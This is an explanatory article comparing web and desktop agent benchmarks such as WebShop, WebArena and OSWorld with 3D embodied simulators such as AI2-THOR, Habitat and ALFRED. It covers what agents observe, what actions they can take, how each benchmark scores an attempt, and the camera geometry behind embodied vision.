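# Web and desktop agent benchmarks compared with 3D embodied simulators: what agents see, what they can do, and what the scores show

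## How interactive agent benchmarks work

An interactive agent benchmark consists of tasks set in running software and a program that scores each attempt. The agent being tested is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing one action after another, and it is now usually built around a large language model. Two families of benchmarks have developed since about 2017. In web and desktop benchmarks, the agent uses websites or ordinary computer programs to do tasks such as buying shoes or correcting a spreadsheet. In embodied benchmarks, it controls a simulated body in a three-dimensional room, sees through a camera on that body, and moves around or handles objects.

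Scoring an agent is more complicated than scoring a model on a fixed list of questions, because what the agent sees at each step depends on what it did before, so nobody can write out all the inputs beforehand. *Habitat* (Savva, Kadian et al., 2019) describes a navigation contest, run on the simulator it introduces, in which contestants therefore submitted code instead of a file of predictions. The organisers ran that code in environments the agents had never visited.

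### One task in a shop, one in a kitchen

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, describe a shopper who wants a black-and-blue sneaker that copes with rain, has puffy soles and costs less than 90 dollars. The agent receives this request on the search page of a simulated online shop, where the only thing it can do is enter a query. The shop returns a page of results. The agent picks a product title, lands on the product's own page, perhaps opens the full description and comes back, selects the colour and presses the Buy button. Every move produces a new page, which the agent reads before it moves again. Buying ends the episode, and a program compares the purchase with the request:

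score = type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price fits) ÷ (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

The sneaker request contains two attributes (waterproof, soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit, so the divisor is 4. A waterproof black-and-blue sneaker for 80 dollars with a hard sole would earn 3/4. The type match lowers the score when the agent buys the wrong kind of product, such as butter instead of plant-based meat. Yao and colleagues report both the average score and the share of episodes that score 1. An agent can score 1 with any sneaker that fits the description, even if it isn't the one the request's writer had in mind.

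The kitchen task, "Put a hot potato slice on the counter," comes from *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019). The agent receives this sentence and a colour (RGB) image from the camera on its simulated body, without labels, depth or a map. It can step forward, turn, look up or down, and act on an object that it marks in the image. It has to find a knife, pick it up, find a potato, cut it, carry a slice to the microwave, heat it and put it on the counter. Each action changes the room or the agent's place in it, and the agent then receives a new image. ALFRED's expert demonstrations average about 50 actions.

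At the end, a program looks up the condition and position of the objects. This kind of check, called a state check, decides success by inspecting the final files, databases or object positions, regardless of how the agent reached them. The potato task has four conditions: some potato must be sliced, a slice must be hot, a slice must be on a counter, and the same slice must be both hot and on the counter. An agent that slices the potato and puts a cold slice on the counter meets two of the four, so it scores 50% on the partial measure but fails the task.

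Mistakes are more serious in a simulated kitchen than in an online shop because some of them can't be undone. An agent shopping online can go back from the wrong product at any time before buying. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of a kitchen agent that slices the only apple in the room when the task called for a whole one.

### The decision process behind the loop

Researchers describe both tasks with the same piece of mathematics, the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Karl Johan Åström set out the general idea in 1965 and operations researchers developed it. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, then applied those techniques to planning in artificial intelligence. The process has five main parts:

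- S, the states. A state is everything that is true of the world at one moment. In the shop it covers the open page and the product records behind it; in the kitchen, the place and condition of every object, including those behind cupboard doors.
- O, the observations. An observation is what the benchmark gives the agent at each step, such as the text of a page or a camera image.
- A, the action space, which is the set of actions the benchmark lets the agent take.
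- T, the transitions. This rule takes the current state and the chosen action to the next state, sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ). In the general theory T gives probabilities, because the same action can have several outcomes.
- R, the reward, a number that records how well the agent did.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent still needs memory because it receives only the observation oₜ, not the full state sₜ. A closed fridge looks the same whether or not the potato is inside, so an agent that doesn't remember looking inside may open it again. *EMBODIEDBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, writes the agent's policy as π(aₜ | L, hₜ), the probability of each action given the instruction L and the history hₜ of earlier actions and images. The aim is to maximize the expected reward at the last step.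 In practice, a model runs inside a harness, software that feeds it observations, keeps its history and carries out its actions. The harness determines how much of hₜ reaches the model. Yang and colleagues mostly passed on only the latest image and a record of past steps, because they found that current models made poor use of several images at once.

The notation varies a little. Yao and colleagues write WebShop as (S, A, T, R, U, O), where U is the set of instructions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWORLD*, a benchmark of full desktop computer tasks, write (S, O, A, T, R) and count the instruction as part of the observation. Yang and colleagues use (S, A, Ω, T, O, L, R), where Ω is the images and O is the relation between states and images. All three works use the same parts, but the contents of those parts differ between web and embodied settings.

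The transition function T differs across benchmarks. In WebShop, each click leads to one fixed next page. In OSWorld, real software determines what happens after an action such as a key press. In Habitat, a forward move covers 25 centimetres unless the agent hits a wall, in which case it may slide along the wall and end up somewhere else. Rewards also differ. WebShop and OSWorld allow fractions between 0 and 1, while EmbodiedBench gives only 1 or 0. OSWorld also rewards an agent for correctly declaring an impossible task impossible.

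Web and desktop benchmarks and 3D embodied simulators can both be described as partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), but this is a fairly weak similarity, since POMDPs also describe machine maintenance and many other problems. The formalism provides a shared vocabulary for the two families, but no reason to expect that 50% on one benchmark means the same as 50% on another.

### Benchmarks on websites and computers

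Web agent benchmarks go back to *World of Bits* (2017), by Shi, Karpathy and colleagues. They thought the simulated games then popular for training agents lacked the variety of things people make for their own use, so they turned to the web. Crowdworkers wrote tasks as questions and showed how to answer them on real sites, and the researchers stored the web traffic so that agents could practise on an offline copy. Agents acted by keyboard and mouse. They could receive both the page's document object model, which is the browser's internal tree of page elements, and its pixels, so the web setting has offered raw images from the beginning. OpenAI's team behind ChatGPT agent later used the codename "World of Bits 2" for its computer-use part, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*.

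WebShop, a 2022 benchmark from Princeton University, simulates a shop with 1.18 million products copied from Amazon and 12,087 shopping instructions written by paid crowdworkers. It was designed to provide real language in large amounts and a reward that a program could compute without human judges. The paper criticizes the low-level clicks and keystrokes of World of Bits as hard to scale, and WebShop replaces them with two kinds of action, searching and choosing.

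An agent on a stored copy of the web can visit only the pages that someone saved, and a live site changes from week to week. To avoid both problems, Zhou, Xu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2023) built four working sites for *WebArena* from open-source software and filled them with data from real sites. The four are a shop, a discussion forum, a site for software projects and a system for managing an online store's content, categories the team chose after going through about 200 examples from their own browsing histories. The environment also includes a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of Wikipedia. Annotators produced WebArena's 812 tasks by filling in 241 templates, so many of the tasks are similar. Some tasks require an answer, which a program or a language model compares with the reference answer. Others require a change to a site, and a program checks the site's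 data or pages.

Researchers at the University of Hong Kong and partners including Carnegie Mellon and Salesforce Research built OSWorld to test agents on a whole computer. They argued that browser-only benchmarks leave out much of what people do at a desk, such as moving data between a spreadsheet and an email program. The 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, inside a virtual machine that the researchers can reset after each attempt. Each task has its own scoring script, and together the scripts use 134 different checking functions. Many tasks begin in the middle of someone's work, with files already open. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* project page announces a repaired version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025, and allows evaluators to leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive. Published OSWorld results can therefore refer to the old or the repaired tasks, and to 369 or 361 of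 them.

By 2026 leading models had little room left to improve on those tasks, and XLANG Lab responded in June with *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026). It has only 108 tasks, but the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with roughly two minutes in the original. In one task, the agent must file an expense claim using evidence from emails, bank records and an earlier report, and new messages may arrive while it works. The lab runs 31 websites for these tasks, including email, banking and team chat. Because an agent can fail a long task at the last step, the benchmark scores the final state against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. Programs do most of the checking, and a language model determines 11.53% of the total score.

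### Benchmarks in simulated rooms

Embodied simulators began as a way to train agents without a physical robot. Kolve, Mottaghi and colleagues (2017) point out in *AI2-THOR* that learning methods of the time needed thousands of attempts, which would wear out a real robot and might damage the room around it. Their simulator, from the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities, had 120 rooms that artists modelled from photographs. Unlike most rivals, it had objects that could change, such as a microwave that opens, a loaf that can be sliced and a tap that runs. The first public paper on the simulator was *Target-driven Visual Navigation in Indoor Scenes using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which describes a version with 32 rooms.

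AI2-THOR is a platform on which others build tasks. After every action, it returns an image and a record of the state of every object. That record is privileged information, meaning facts from the simulator's internal state that a camera would not supply. Benchmark designers decide how much of it their agents get.

Habitat, which Facebook AI Research built with several universities and Intel Labs, is also a platform, and its makers cared most about speed. Savva and colleagues contrasted "internet AI", which finds patterns in collected images and text, with embodied AI, which has to act, and they expected simulators to take over the role that datasets had played. Habitat could render more than 10,000 images a second, compared with tens for AI2-THOR by their count. In the paper's main test, an agent navigates to a point in a 3D reconstruction of a building and succeeds if it stops within 20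 centimetres of the target. A second measure, success weighted by path length, multiplies success (1 or 0) by l/max(p, l), where l is the length of the shortest route and p is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that reaches the target by travelling 20 metres when the shortest route is 10 metres scores 0.5.

ALFRED has agents follow language instructions to do household tasks in the AI2-THOR rooms. Researchers at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon, the Allen Institute and NVIDIA collected 25,743 instructions for 8,055 demonstrations of seven types of task. Earlier work on following instructions in buildings had mostly used static scenes, and they wanted tasks in which the agent changes its surroundings, sometimes irreversibly. A planner with full knowledge of each room produced the demonstrations, but the agents being tested see only the camera's view. Researchers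 still use ALFRED, sometimes in modified form. *AgentSpec* (2026) uses seven ALFRED tasks as a small test suite and gives the agent a list of nearby visible objects along with the image.

The two lines also share people. Yonatan Bisk is an author of both ALFRED and WebArena.

In *BEHAVIOR-1K*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) objected that researchers invent the tasks in all such benchmarks. The group, centred on Stanford University, instead asked 1,461 people what they would like a robot to do for them. Scrubbing the bathroom floor ranked near the top and playing games near the bottom. The benchmark combines the 909 most wanted activities with 91 from the group's earlier *BEHAVIOR* (2021). The activities take place in 50 scenes with more than 9,000 object models, in a simulator that also handles liquids, cloth and heat. Goals are written as logical statements about objects, for example that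 the food is cooked and on a plate, so volunteers and paid annotators without technical training could write them. Any arrangement that makes the statements true counts as a solution.

EmbodiedBench, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and partners, uses older simulators to test a newer kind of agent, general image-and-text models. According to the paper, existing tests of these models in embodied settings covered only high-level planning, so its 1,128 tasks span two levels of action. In two environments, one built on AI2-THOR and one on Habitat 2.0, the agent chooses high-level skills such as "pick up the apple", and the simulator carries out the detailed movements. The other two, one for navigation and one for a robot arm, require low-level actions, single movements such as a step, a turn or a change in the position of the robot's hand.

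The table lists each benchmark's interface as its makers describe it. An accessibility tree is a text list of the elements on a page or screen, with their roles and names. Software makers originally provided these trees for screen readers.

| Benchmark | World | Usual observation | Usual action | Scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (2022) | Simulated shop with 1.18 million products | Simplified page text, with product images for some models | Search for a phrase or choose a button | Match between purchase and request, from 0 to 1 |
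| WebArena (2023) | Working copies of common types of website | Accessibility tree, page code or screenshot | Click, type, scroll, switch tabs, open an address | Comparison of answers, or state check |
| OSWorld (2024) | Ubuntu desktop with real programs | Screenshot, accessibility tree or both | Mouse and keyboard commands in code | State check with a script for each task |
| OSWorld 2.0 (2026) | Desktop with 31 self-hosted websites | Screenshot | Mouse and keyboard commands | Checkpoints on the final state, a few with a model as judge |
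| AI2-THOR (2017) | 120 rooms with changeable objects | Camera image, with object records available | Discrete commands such as "move ahead" | None of its own; each task supplies one |
| Habitat (2019) | 3D reconstructions of buildings | Colour image, depth or both, plus position | Forward, left, right, stop | Stop within 20 cm of the goal; path length |
| ALFRED (2019) | 120 AI2-THOR rooms | First-person RGB image | 13 actions, with a mask to mark the object | State check on all goal conditions, with a partial measure |
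| BEHAVIOR-1K (2024) | 50 homes, shops, offices and other scenes | Camera images | Joint commands, or skills such as "pick" and "wipe" | State check against logical goal conditions |
| EmbodiedBench (2025) | Four environments on existing simulators | Camera image and text feedback | High-level skills in two, low-level actions in two | 1 if the agent achieves the instruction, otherwise 0 |

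## What the agent sees

Benchmark designers can present the same shop page to an agent as a few lines of plain text, a long file of code or a screenshot of two million pixels. In a simulated kitchen, they can supply only a camera image or a complete list of everything in the room. The agent has to infer or search for any information the observation leaves out, or act without it.

### Text formats on the web

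WebShop can present every page in two ways. HTML mode produces an ordinary web page for a person to use in a browser. Simple mode strips out the code that only a browser needs and keeps the text, including the names of the things the agent can click. Yao and colleagues trained and tested all their models in simple mode but collected the human scores in HTML mode. It isn't obvious which mode made the task easier, because the human shoppers had the layout and photographs, while the models had short, clean text and a ready-made list of possible clicks.

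The models got some information from the photographs through ResNet-50, an image-recognition network that turned each picture into 512 numbers. They received a version of those numbers together with the text. The numbers can indicate that a shoe is mostly dark, but they probably don't capture the small print on a label. Both modes hide the attributes used in scoring. For example, "waterproof" is on a hidden list attached to the sneaker, and the agent has to infer it from the seller's description.

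WebShop's software could also have let agents learn from raw pixels, but Yao and colleagues decided against this because they objected to low-level actions. They also pointed out that a short program can translate any new web page into the simple format. With two minor additions to the code, agents trained in the simulated shop could use the real Amazon and eBay sites. The drawback is that whoever writes the program decides which parts of the page the agent sees.

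In WebArena, the agent always sees the page's URL, the open tabs and the content of the active tab. Whoever runs the test can choose to present that content as the page source, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. The tree lists each element's role, name and properties, such as whether it can take keyboard focus. It is much shorter than the source but keeps most of the structure. Zhou and colleagues used the tree in their own experiments and put a number in front of every element.

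The table shows how an "Add to Cart" button might look in each format, including the three that OSWorld uses. The WebArena entry comes from the prompt Zhou and colleagues gave their models. The other entries are made-up examples that follow each benchmark's format.

| Format | The button as the agent receives it | What the format discloses | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified text (WebShop) | `Add to Cart`, in a list of choices | Name, and that the agent can click it | Position, size, appearance |
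| Page source (WebArena) | `<button type="submit" class="tocart"><span>Add to Cart</span></button>` | Name, role, place in the page's structure | How the browser draws it |
| Accessibility tree (WebArena) | `[1757] button 'Add to Cart'` | Name, role, a number to use in the action | Position, appearance |
| Filtered accessibility tree (OSWorld) | `push-button  Add to Cart  (1210, 640)  (140, 42)` | Name, role, position, size | Appearance |
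| Marked screenshot (OSWorld) | A picture with a box numbered 12 around the button, and the line `12  push-button  Add to Cart` | Name, role, appearance, a number to use in the action | Exact coordinates |
| Raw screenshot (OSWorld) | 5,880 pixels that form a coloured rectangle with words on it | Appearance and surroundings | Role, and name unless the agent can read it |

The formats differ most in how much grounding they leave to the agent. Grounding means turning a description, such as "the button that buys this", into the element, pixel or place to act on. When the elements are numbered, the agent only has to pick the right number, such as 1757. With a raw screenshot, it must read the words, judge from the shape that they are on a button and estimate where the button's center is.

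Text can also contain information that a picture doesn't. Xie and colleagues give the example of the Print button in LibreOffice, the office software on OSWorld's desktop. On the screen the button is a small drawing of a printer, but its name in the accessibility tree is "Print", so an agent that reads the tree doesn't need to recognise the drawing. For the black-and-blue sneaker, a photograph is more useful, because it shows the colours even if the seller didn't write them down, in which case they aren't in the tree.

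### Why accessibility trees can be huge or missing

The accessibility tree for a single web page is usually manageable. The tree for a whole desktop covers every open program, down to individual spreadsheet cells, and includes attributes and formatting code for each element. Xie and colleagues found that OSWorld's raw tree usually exceeds a million tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text), which was more than any model in their 2024 tests could usefully take in at every step.

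A filter therefore keeps only useful types of element, such as buttons, links, text fields and table cells. Each element must also be visible on the screen, be enabled or otherwise usable, and have a size and a name, text or an image. The agent receives each one's type, name, text, position and size. In a sample of filtered trees, about 90% fit within 6,000 tokens. However, if a program's makers gave a control no name, text or image in the tree, the filter removes it even though a person can see it on the screen.

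The accessibility tree relies on descriptions from software makers, who don't always write them well. *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (Gou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2024 survey of the top one million websites, which found accessibility errors on 95.9% of home pages, with an average of 56.8 errors per page. Typical errors were images without a text alternative and form fields without a label. A long page can have dozens of errors and still be mostly readable, but an agent relying on the tree will regularly meet an unnamed field. Xie and colleagues didn't find the problem serious in OSWorld's own set of programs, but they saw no guarantee that other software would be as well labelled.

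A marked screenshot, also called Set-of-Marks, has numbered boxes drawn on its elements so that the agent can name a number instead of a position. It was meant to combine the advantages of text and picture. In the original method, an image model divides the picture into regions and places the marks. OSWorld instead takes the boxes from the filtered accessibility tree and also gives the agent a text table with the type, name and text of each numbered element. Elements missing from the tree therefore get no box. Xie and colleagues show examples of misleading boxes and suspect that the large number of boxes in a spreadsheet confuses the agent more than it helps. Some tasks also require a particular point inside an element, such as a spot in a photograph, which the boxes don't mark.

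### The move to screenshots alone

OSWorld's raw screenshot shows the entire screen at 1920 × 1080 pixels, including the position and shape of the mouse pointer. Agents in 2024 did worst overall with this format, but Xie and colleagues argued that it should become the standard in the long run. A screenshot needs no special support from the software, works even when the agent can access only the display, and avoids the need to read tens of thousands of tokens at each step.

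Gou and colleagues made a similar case in the same year. They wanted agents to have what they called a human-like embodiment, seeing the computer only through the screen and acting on it only with the mouse and keyboard. Besides the missing labels, they objected to the number of tokens text uses, citing a measurement in which the source of a page took up to ten times as many tokens as a picture of it. They also noted that producing an accessibility tree can be slow, which delays every step of a long task.

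A screenshot doesn't show where a link leads, what is further down the page or the rest of a sentence that is too long for its cell, though some of this is in the page source. The claim that the picture on the screen is complete by design, containing all the information relevant to the user, therefore goes too far. A stronger argument for screenshots is that they contain what a person would have at that moment, and people manage to use software with that.

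According to Gou and colleagues, grounding held screenshot-only agents back. A model could often write a sensible plan, such as opening the shopping cart, but could not locate the cart on the screen. Screenshots are also large for image models. Text on a screenshot often becomes legible only above 1,000 pixels, but the model they adapted came from a family originally built for images 336 pixels wide, so they raised the limit to 1,344 × 1,344.

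The training data for UGround, a model that finds elements on a screen, came mostly from web pages, because a browser holds each page both as code and as a picture. The code gives the name and exact position of every element, and the picture shows its appearance. Together they yielded several descriptions of the same element. A shop's logo, for example, could be the red icon with the shop's name, the button at the top left corner or the way back to the homepage. The finished dataset covered 10 million elements on 1.3 million screenshots. An agent using UGround doesn't need the page source while it works, although the model's training relied largely on it.

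By June 2026, screenshots had become the only observation in a leading desktop benchmark, *OSWORLD 2.0*, which reports tests of seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. This makes the scores easier to compare, since no model had a text list of the elements on screen while another had to find them by eye. According to the paper, the agents' failures on these long tasks no longer came from basic control of the interface. But visual grounding was still their most common activity, accounting for 15.5% of the five-step windows in the paper's analysis, ahead of carrying out actions at 10.1%.

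Agents that work from screenshots can still read text. About a quarter of the agents' actions in OSWorld 2.0 were terminal commands, and a terminal can print a file's contents on the screen, where the next screenshot captures them. Much of what a computer stores is already text, so an agent on a computer can often get what it needs to know in written form.

### What a 3D simulator can supply

A simulator computes each camera image from a complete description of the scene, including the name, position and condition of every object. It could just as easily give the agent that description, which is called privileged information because a robot in a real kitchen has only its sensors.

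Habitat's main navigation test gives the agent a first-person colour image, a depth image or both. A depth image records the distance to the nearest surface at each pixel. The agent also receives its exact position and heading relative to the starting point. Providing depth is reasonable because real robots can carry depth cameras, although those cameras make errors. Exact position is harder to justify, because a robot inside a building has to estimate its position and the errors build up as it moves. Exact position matters a good deal in this test because the agent receives the goal as coordinates, so with depth as well it can do the task without recognising any objects.

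AI2-THOR's object records contain much more information, and two benchmarks can use the same simulated kitchen but give the agent very different observations. ALFRED withholds the records, so an agent has to recognise the potato and the microwave in the image. An agent given AgentSpec's list of visible objects can read that there is a potato.

An object list resembles an accessibility tree, since both let an agent read what is present instead of recognizing it in an image. But accessibility trees are part of ordinary software, so an agent tested with one can often use one on a real computer too. A real kitchen has no object list, so a household robot would need another system to produce one from its camera images, and such systems make mistakes.

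In a third type of simulator, a physics engine governs how bodies and objects move. *Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) describes a survival game of this type in which the agent looks for food and avoids predators. The agent sees a first-person image of only 96 × 96 pixels, with colour and depth, that includes its own hands. It also receives the movement of its body since the last image, the position and orientation of each hand relative to the body, its remaining energy and the time left. Two further signals indicate whether each hand is holding an object or close enough to grasp one.

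The designers chose these inputs so that agents would get no facts about the game's internal state that human players lack. Albrecht and colleagues collected 215 hours of play from people using virtual reality headsets in the same game. This makes the comparison with people fairer than WebShop's, where people and agents had different versions of the page. The match isn't perfect, because agents receive depth as a number for each pixel and people don't. Because of the low resolution, the designers made most objects much larger than in real life and always put food near buildings or certain large trees, which the agent can make out from far away.

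Designers can also use privileged information without showing it to the agent. In *ESI-BENCH*, Hong, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 3,081 questions about space in the simulated homes and offices of BEHAVIOR-1K. They read each object's size, position and condition from the simulator to set up the scenes and derive the correct answers. They also used object masks, which mark the pixels belonging to each object, to check that the right things were visible in each view. In the main test, the agent receives only first-person images and has to move around and handle objects to find the answer. Similarly, in OSWorld, a scoring script can open files that the agent never looked at.

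*EmbodiedExploreGym* (Ji, Feng and colleagues, November 2026) is a newer benchmark in which the agent's tools handle some of the perception. Its tasks are set in 11 indoor and outdoor scenes, and the agent receives first-person colour images and text from the tools it uses. Some tasks also supply the names and descriptions of places, which the agent can use as destinations. To approach something in view, the agent draws a box around it in the image. The tool then separates the object from its background, estimates its distance and moves the agent along a passable route. The agent never sees a depth value or a map, but it doesn't need to judge the distance itself. Ji and colleagues chose this design because they wanted to test planning.

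| Observation | Where agents receive it | What it discloses | Privileged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person RGB image | ALFRED, ESI-Bench, EmbodiedExploreGym | Colours and shapes in front of the camera | No |
| Depth image | Habitat, Avalon | Distance to the surface at each pixel | Not for a robot with a depth camera, though simulated depth may be unrealistically exact |
| Pose | Habitat (position and heading), Avalon (body movement and hands) | Where the agent or its hands are | Exact position in a building is; hand position isn't, since a robot can measure its own joints |
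| Object masks | Simulators can supply them; ESI-Bench uses them only to check its tasks | Which pixels belong to which object | Yes, unless a model estimates them from the image |
| Object records or lists | Available in AI2-THOR; AgentSpec supplies a list of visible objects | Names, and in full records also conditions | Yes |
| Text descriptions and feedback | EmbodiedExploreGym, EmbodiedBench | Names of places, results of actions | Depends on whether a robot could have obtained the same facts |

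### Why a screenshot and a camera image differ

Many desktop agents and many embodied agents now work from pixels alone, but screenshots and camera images pose different vision problems. Designers make screens for people to read, so they label most of the controls, keep the text legible and lay everything out on a flat surface. An "Add to Cart" button that is 42 pixels tall stays that height until somebody zooms or changes the display settings. An object in a 3D simulator, such as a potato, has no label, and its size in the image changes as the agent moves closer or farther away.

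Simple geometry gives the size of the change. In a pinhole camera, the usual model for a simulated one, light from the top and bottom of an object passes through a single point and lands on the image. The triangle in front of that point and the triangle behind it have the same shape, which gives

pixel height = focal length × object height ÷ distance

The object's height and its distance must be in the same unit, and the focal length is in pixels. It follows from the width of the image and the field of view, the angle that the camera takes in:

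focal length = (image width ÷ 2) ÷ tan(field of view ÷ 2)

For an image 500 pixels wide and an assumed field of view of 90°, the focal length is 250 ÷ tan 45°, or 250 pixels. A mug 10 cm tall and 1 m away is then 250 × 0.1 ÷ 1 = 25 pixels tall. At 3 m it is about 8 pixels tall, which leaves few pixels to show its handle. A 30 cm object at 3 m, such as a large vase, is 250 × 0.3 ÷ 3 = 25 pixels tall, the same as the mug at 1 m.

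The pixel height thus depends only on the ratio of size to distance, so even an exact measurement of it cannot determine either one alone. People rely on other clues, such as the table an object stands on or the usual size of a mug, and a model can learn to do the same. A depth image gives the distance, so the formula can be solved for the object's height. An agent with only a colour camera can also work out size and distance by moving. The last column of the table shows the effect of moving 25 cm towards the object, the length of a forward step in Habitat.

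| Object | Distance | Pixel height | Pixel height after a 25 cm step forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm mug | 1 m | 25 | 33 |
| 10 cm mug | 3 m | 8 | 9 |
| 30 cm vase | 3 m | 25 | 27 |

The near mug grows by a third and the distant vase by less than a tenth, so one step is enough to tell them apart. In some ESI-Bench tasks, an object looks larger or nearer than it is until the agent finds a better viewpoint. Other ESI-Bench tasks use mirrors, which make an object appear to be somewhere it isn't, or scenes in which several objects look like one from some viewpoints.

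The formula also explains why the fruit in Avalon is so large. If Avalon's camera had the same 90° field of view, its 96-pixel-wide image would give a focal length of 48 pixels, and a 10 cm fruit 3 m away would be less than 2 pixels tall. An OSWorld screenshot contains 225 times as many pixels as an Avalon image, but it can still be hard to interpret because it may hold hundreds of small words and icons, any of which could matter.

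Lighting also changes how physical objects look. A red mug is darker in shadow and paler under a lamp, and it may reflect the window, whereas a red button on a screen has practically the same colour values every time the program draws it. Simulators vary in how much of this they reproduce. OmniGibson, the simulator ESI-Bench runs on, models transparent materials, realistic light and reflections.

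Screens share some of the visual difficulties of rooms. Windows cover one another, pop-ups cover text, and shop pages are full of photographs with their own perspective and shadows. In OSWorld 2.0, 45 of the 108 tasks require visual or spatial precision, including one in which the agent must reconstruct an object in FreeCAD, a 3D design program. Shrinking a screenshot also has an effect like distance. If the harness reduces a 1920 × 1080 image to 768 × 432 before passing it to the model, letters 20 pixels tall become 8 pixels tall, about the size of the mug at 3 m. Screen layouts are still more stable than views of a room, where a memorised pixel position would be useless after the agent's first step. Xie and colleagues worried that agents would memorise positions on screen, so OSWorld lets evaluators change the resolution.

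### What stays out of view

Even in simple web tasks, the page in front of the agent doesn't always show everything it needs. Digital settings are often described as fully visible, in contrast to partly hidden embodied ones, but that description is wrong.

WebArena has a setting that limits the observation to the part of the page that fits in the browser window, so the agent has to scroll to see the rest, as a person would. Without this limit, an agent that reads the page as text can receive the whole page at once. The setting exists because many models could not process a long page or a very tall image.

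Tabs and search results also limit what the agent sees. WebArena's observation includes the list of open tabs but only the content of the active one, so an agent comparing a map with an encyclopedia article must remember one while it reads the other. In WebShop, a search returns 50 of the 1.18 million products, ten to a page. When Yao and colleagues used a shopper's exact request as the search query, the product it described was on the first page only about a third of the time, and more than half the time it was not among the 50. Another product may fit the request equally well, but the agent has to decide whether to keep looking without having seen the remaining products.

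Other facts are in records that the task doesn't mention. One WebArena task asks when the user last bought shampoo, and the agent has to look through the order history of a customer with more than 35 orders over two years. OSWorld 2.0 was designed to include many more of these unstated facts. By its makers' count, 43 of the 108 tasks depend on facts that the agent has to infer or recover. In the expense claim, the employee's details are in an earlier report, and the instructions don't say so.

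Some of the missing information doesn't exist yet when the agent starts. In ten of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, emails or chat messages arrive during the work and change what the agent should do, so what it has already read may be out of date. In six tasks the display keeps changing, for instance when a pop-up moves after the screenshot but before the click. Six tasks require the agent to ask the user, played by a language model with a fixed set of facts, for information that isn't on the computer. Some tasks fall into more than one of these categories. The OSWorld 2.0 paper reports that agents did worst where they had to recover such information and keep it up to date.

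The harness can also limit what the agent sees. In the main OSWorld experiments of 2024, the model received only the three most recent observations and actions. It could no longer see a figure it had read in an email four steps earlier, unless it had written the figure down.

An agent in a simulated room sees only what is visible from where it stands. If its camera has a 90° field of view, it must turn at least three times to look all the way around. Even then, furniture and closed cupboards can hide objects. Some ESI-Bench questions can't be answered by looking from any angle. For example, the agent may have to try putting one object inside another to find out whether it fits. In EmbodiedExploreGym, simulated characters also have information that the agent can get only by walking up to them and starting a conversation.

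In both settings the agent sees only part of the environment, but software usually has clearer clues to where the rest is. A scroll bar shows that the page continues, tabs have titles, and a link is labeled "My Orders". A cupboard door has no label, so an agent looking for potatoes has to rely on general knowledge of where people keep them. Software's advantage is smaller in the longer desktop tasks, because no link leads from the expense form to the old report with the employee's details.

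Recognising something a second time is also easier on a computer. An order on a web page has the same number in the same typeface when the agent returns to it, whereas an agent that walks round a table in a 3D simulator sees a mug from behind, at a different size and in different light, and must decide whether it is the same mug. ESI-Bench includes counting tasks that require this kind of matching, with objects hidden behind one another or inside containers, and an agent that fails to match its views of an object will count it twice.

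## What the agent can do

Benchmarks differ in how much detail the agent must specify for each action. To press an "Add to Cart" button, an agent in WebShop names the button, while one in OSWorld must give the position of a pixel on the screen. Embodied benchmarks cover an even wider range. Some accept commands such as "pick up the apple" and leave the movements to the simulator, while others require the exact position and orientation of a robot's hand.

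### Actions on websites and desktops

In WebShop, the agent can only search for a phrase on the search page and can only choose a button on every other page. Choosing a button works like following a web link, so the agent never handles a mouse pointer. Because the two actions are never available together, Yao and colleagues could use a separate model for each. They trained a language model on 1,421 examples from human shoppers to write queries, and built a second model to score each available button.

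WebArena gives the agent 12 commands that imitate using a browser with a keyboard and mouse. Six work on the page: click, hover, type, press a key combination, scroll and do nothing. Three open, close and switch tabs, and the other three go back, go forward or open an address. The agent can identify an element to click by its screen coordinates or by the number in front of it in the text of the page. For example, `click [1582]` presses the button that the observation lists as `[1582] Add to Cart`.

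Zhou and colleagues call choosing an element by number an "n-way classification problem" because the agent picks one of the page's n labels, much as an image classifier picks "cat" from a fixed list of animals. The number also distinguishes buttons that have the same name. Both ways of pointing lead to the same click, so evaluators can compare the step counts of agents that read text with those of agents that work from screenshots.

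OSWorld's agent writes short pieces of Python code for pyautogui, a software library that moves the mouse and presses keys. For example, `click(300, 540)` clicks the point 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. Other functions drag, scroll, type text or hold down a key. The agent can also put these functions in a loop, for instance to press the down arrow 20 times in a single action. It has three special actions as well: WAIT to let time pass, DONE to declare the task finished and FAIL to declare it impossible.

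The table shows how an agent would search a shop for red shoes in each format. The element number and the coordinates are made up.

| Benchmark | What the agent writes | What the agent has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop | `search[red shoes]` | The query |
| WebArena | `type [164] [red shoes]`, then `press [enter]` | The query, and the number of the search box |
| OSWorld | `click(640, 120)`, `write('red shoes')`, `press('enter')` | The query, and the position of the search box |

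Agents in the same benchmark don't always use the same action format. In *OSWORLD 2.0*, Claude models act through Anthropic's computer-use tool, while the other models write pyautogui code. Both formats control a mouse and keyboard, but a model may have been trained more on one than the other.

### How much a benchmark should simplify

Xie and colleagues object to action lists made only for browsers because these lists leave out things people do on a computer, such as right-clicking and Ctrl-clicking to select several items. They argue that such a list limits what an agent can learn. If the only way to rename a file is through a right-click menu, an agent that can't right-click will fail however well it plans.

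A fixed list of actions limits an agent only when a task requires an action that isn't on the list. WebArena's list is probably adequate for most of its own tasks, such as looking through old orders or posting on a forum, because they take mostly clicks and typing. It would work poorly for OSWorld, where an agent may have to drag a selection across a photograph.

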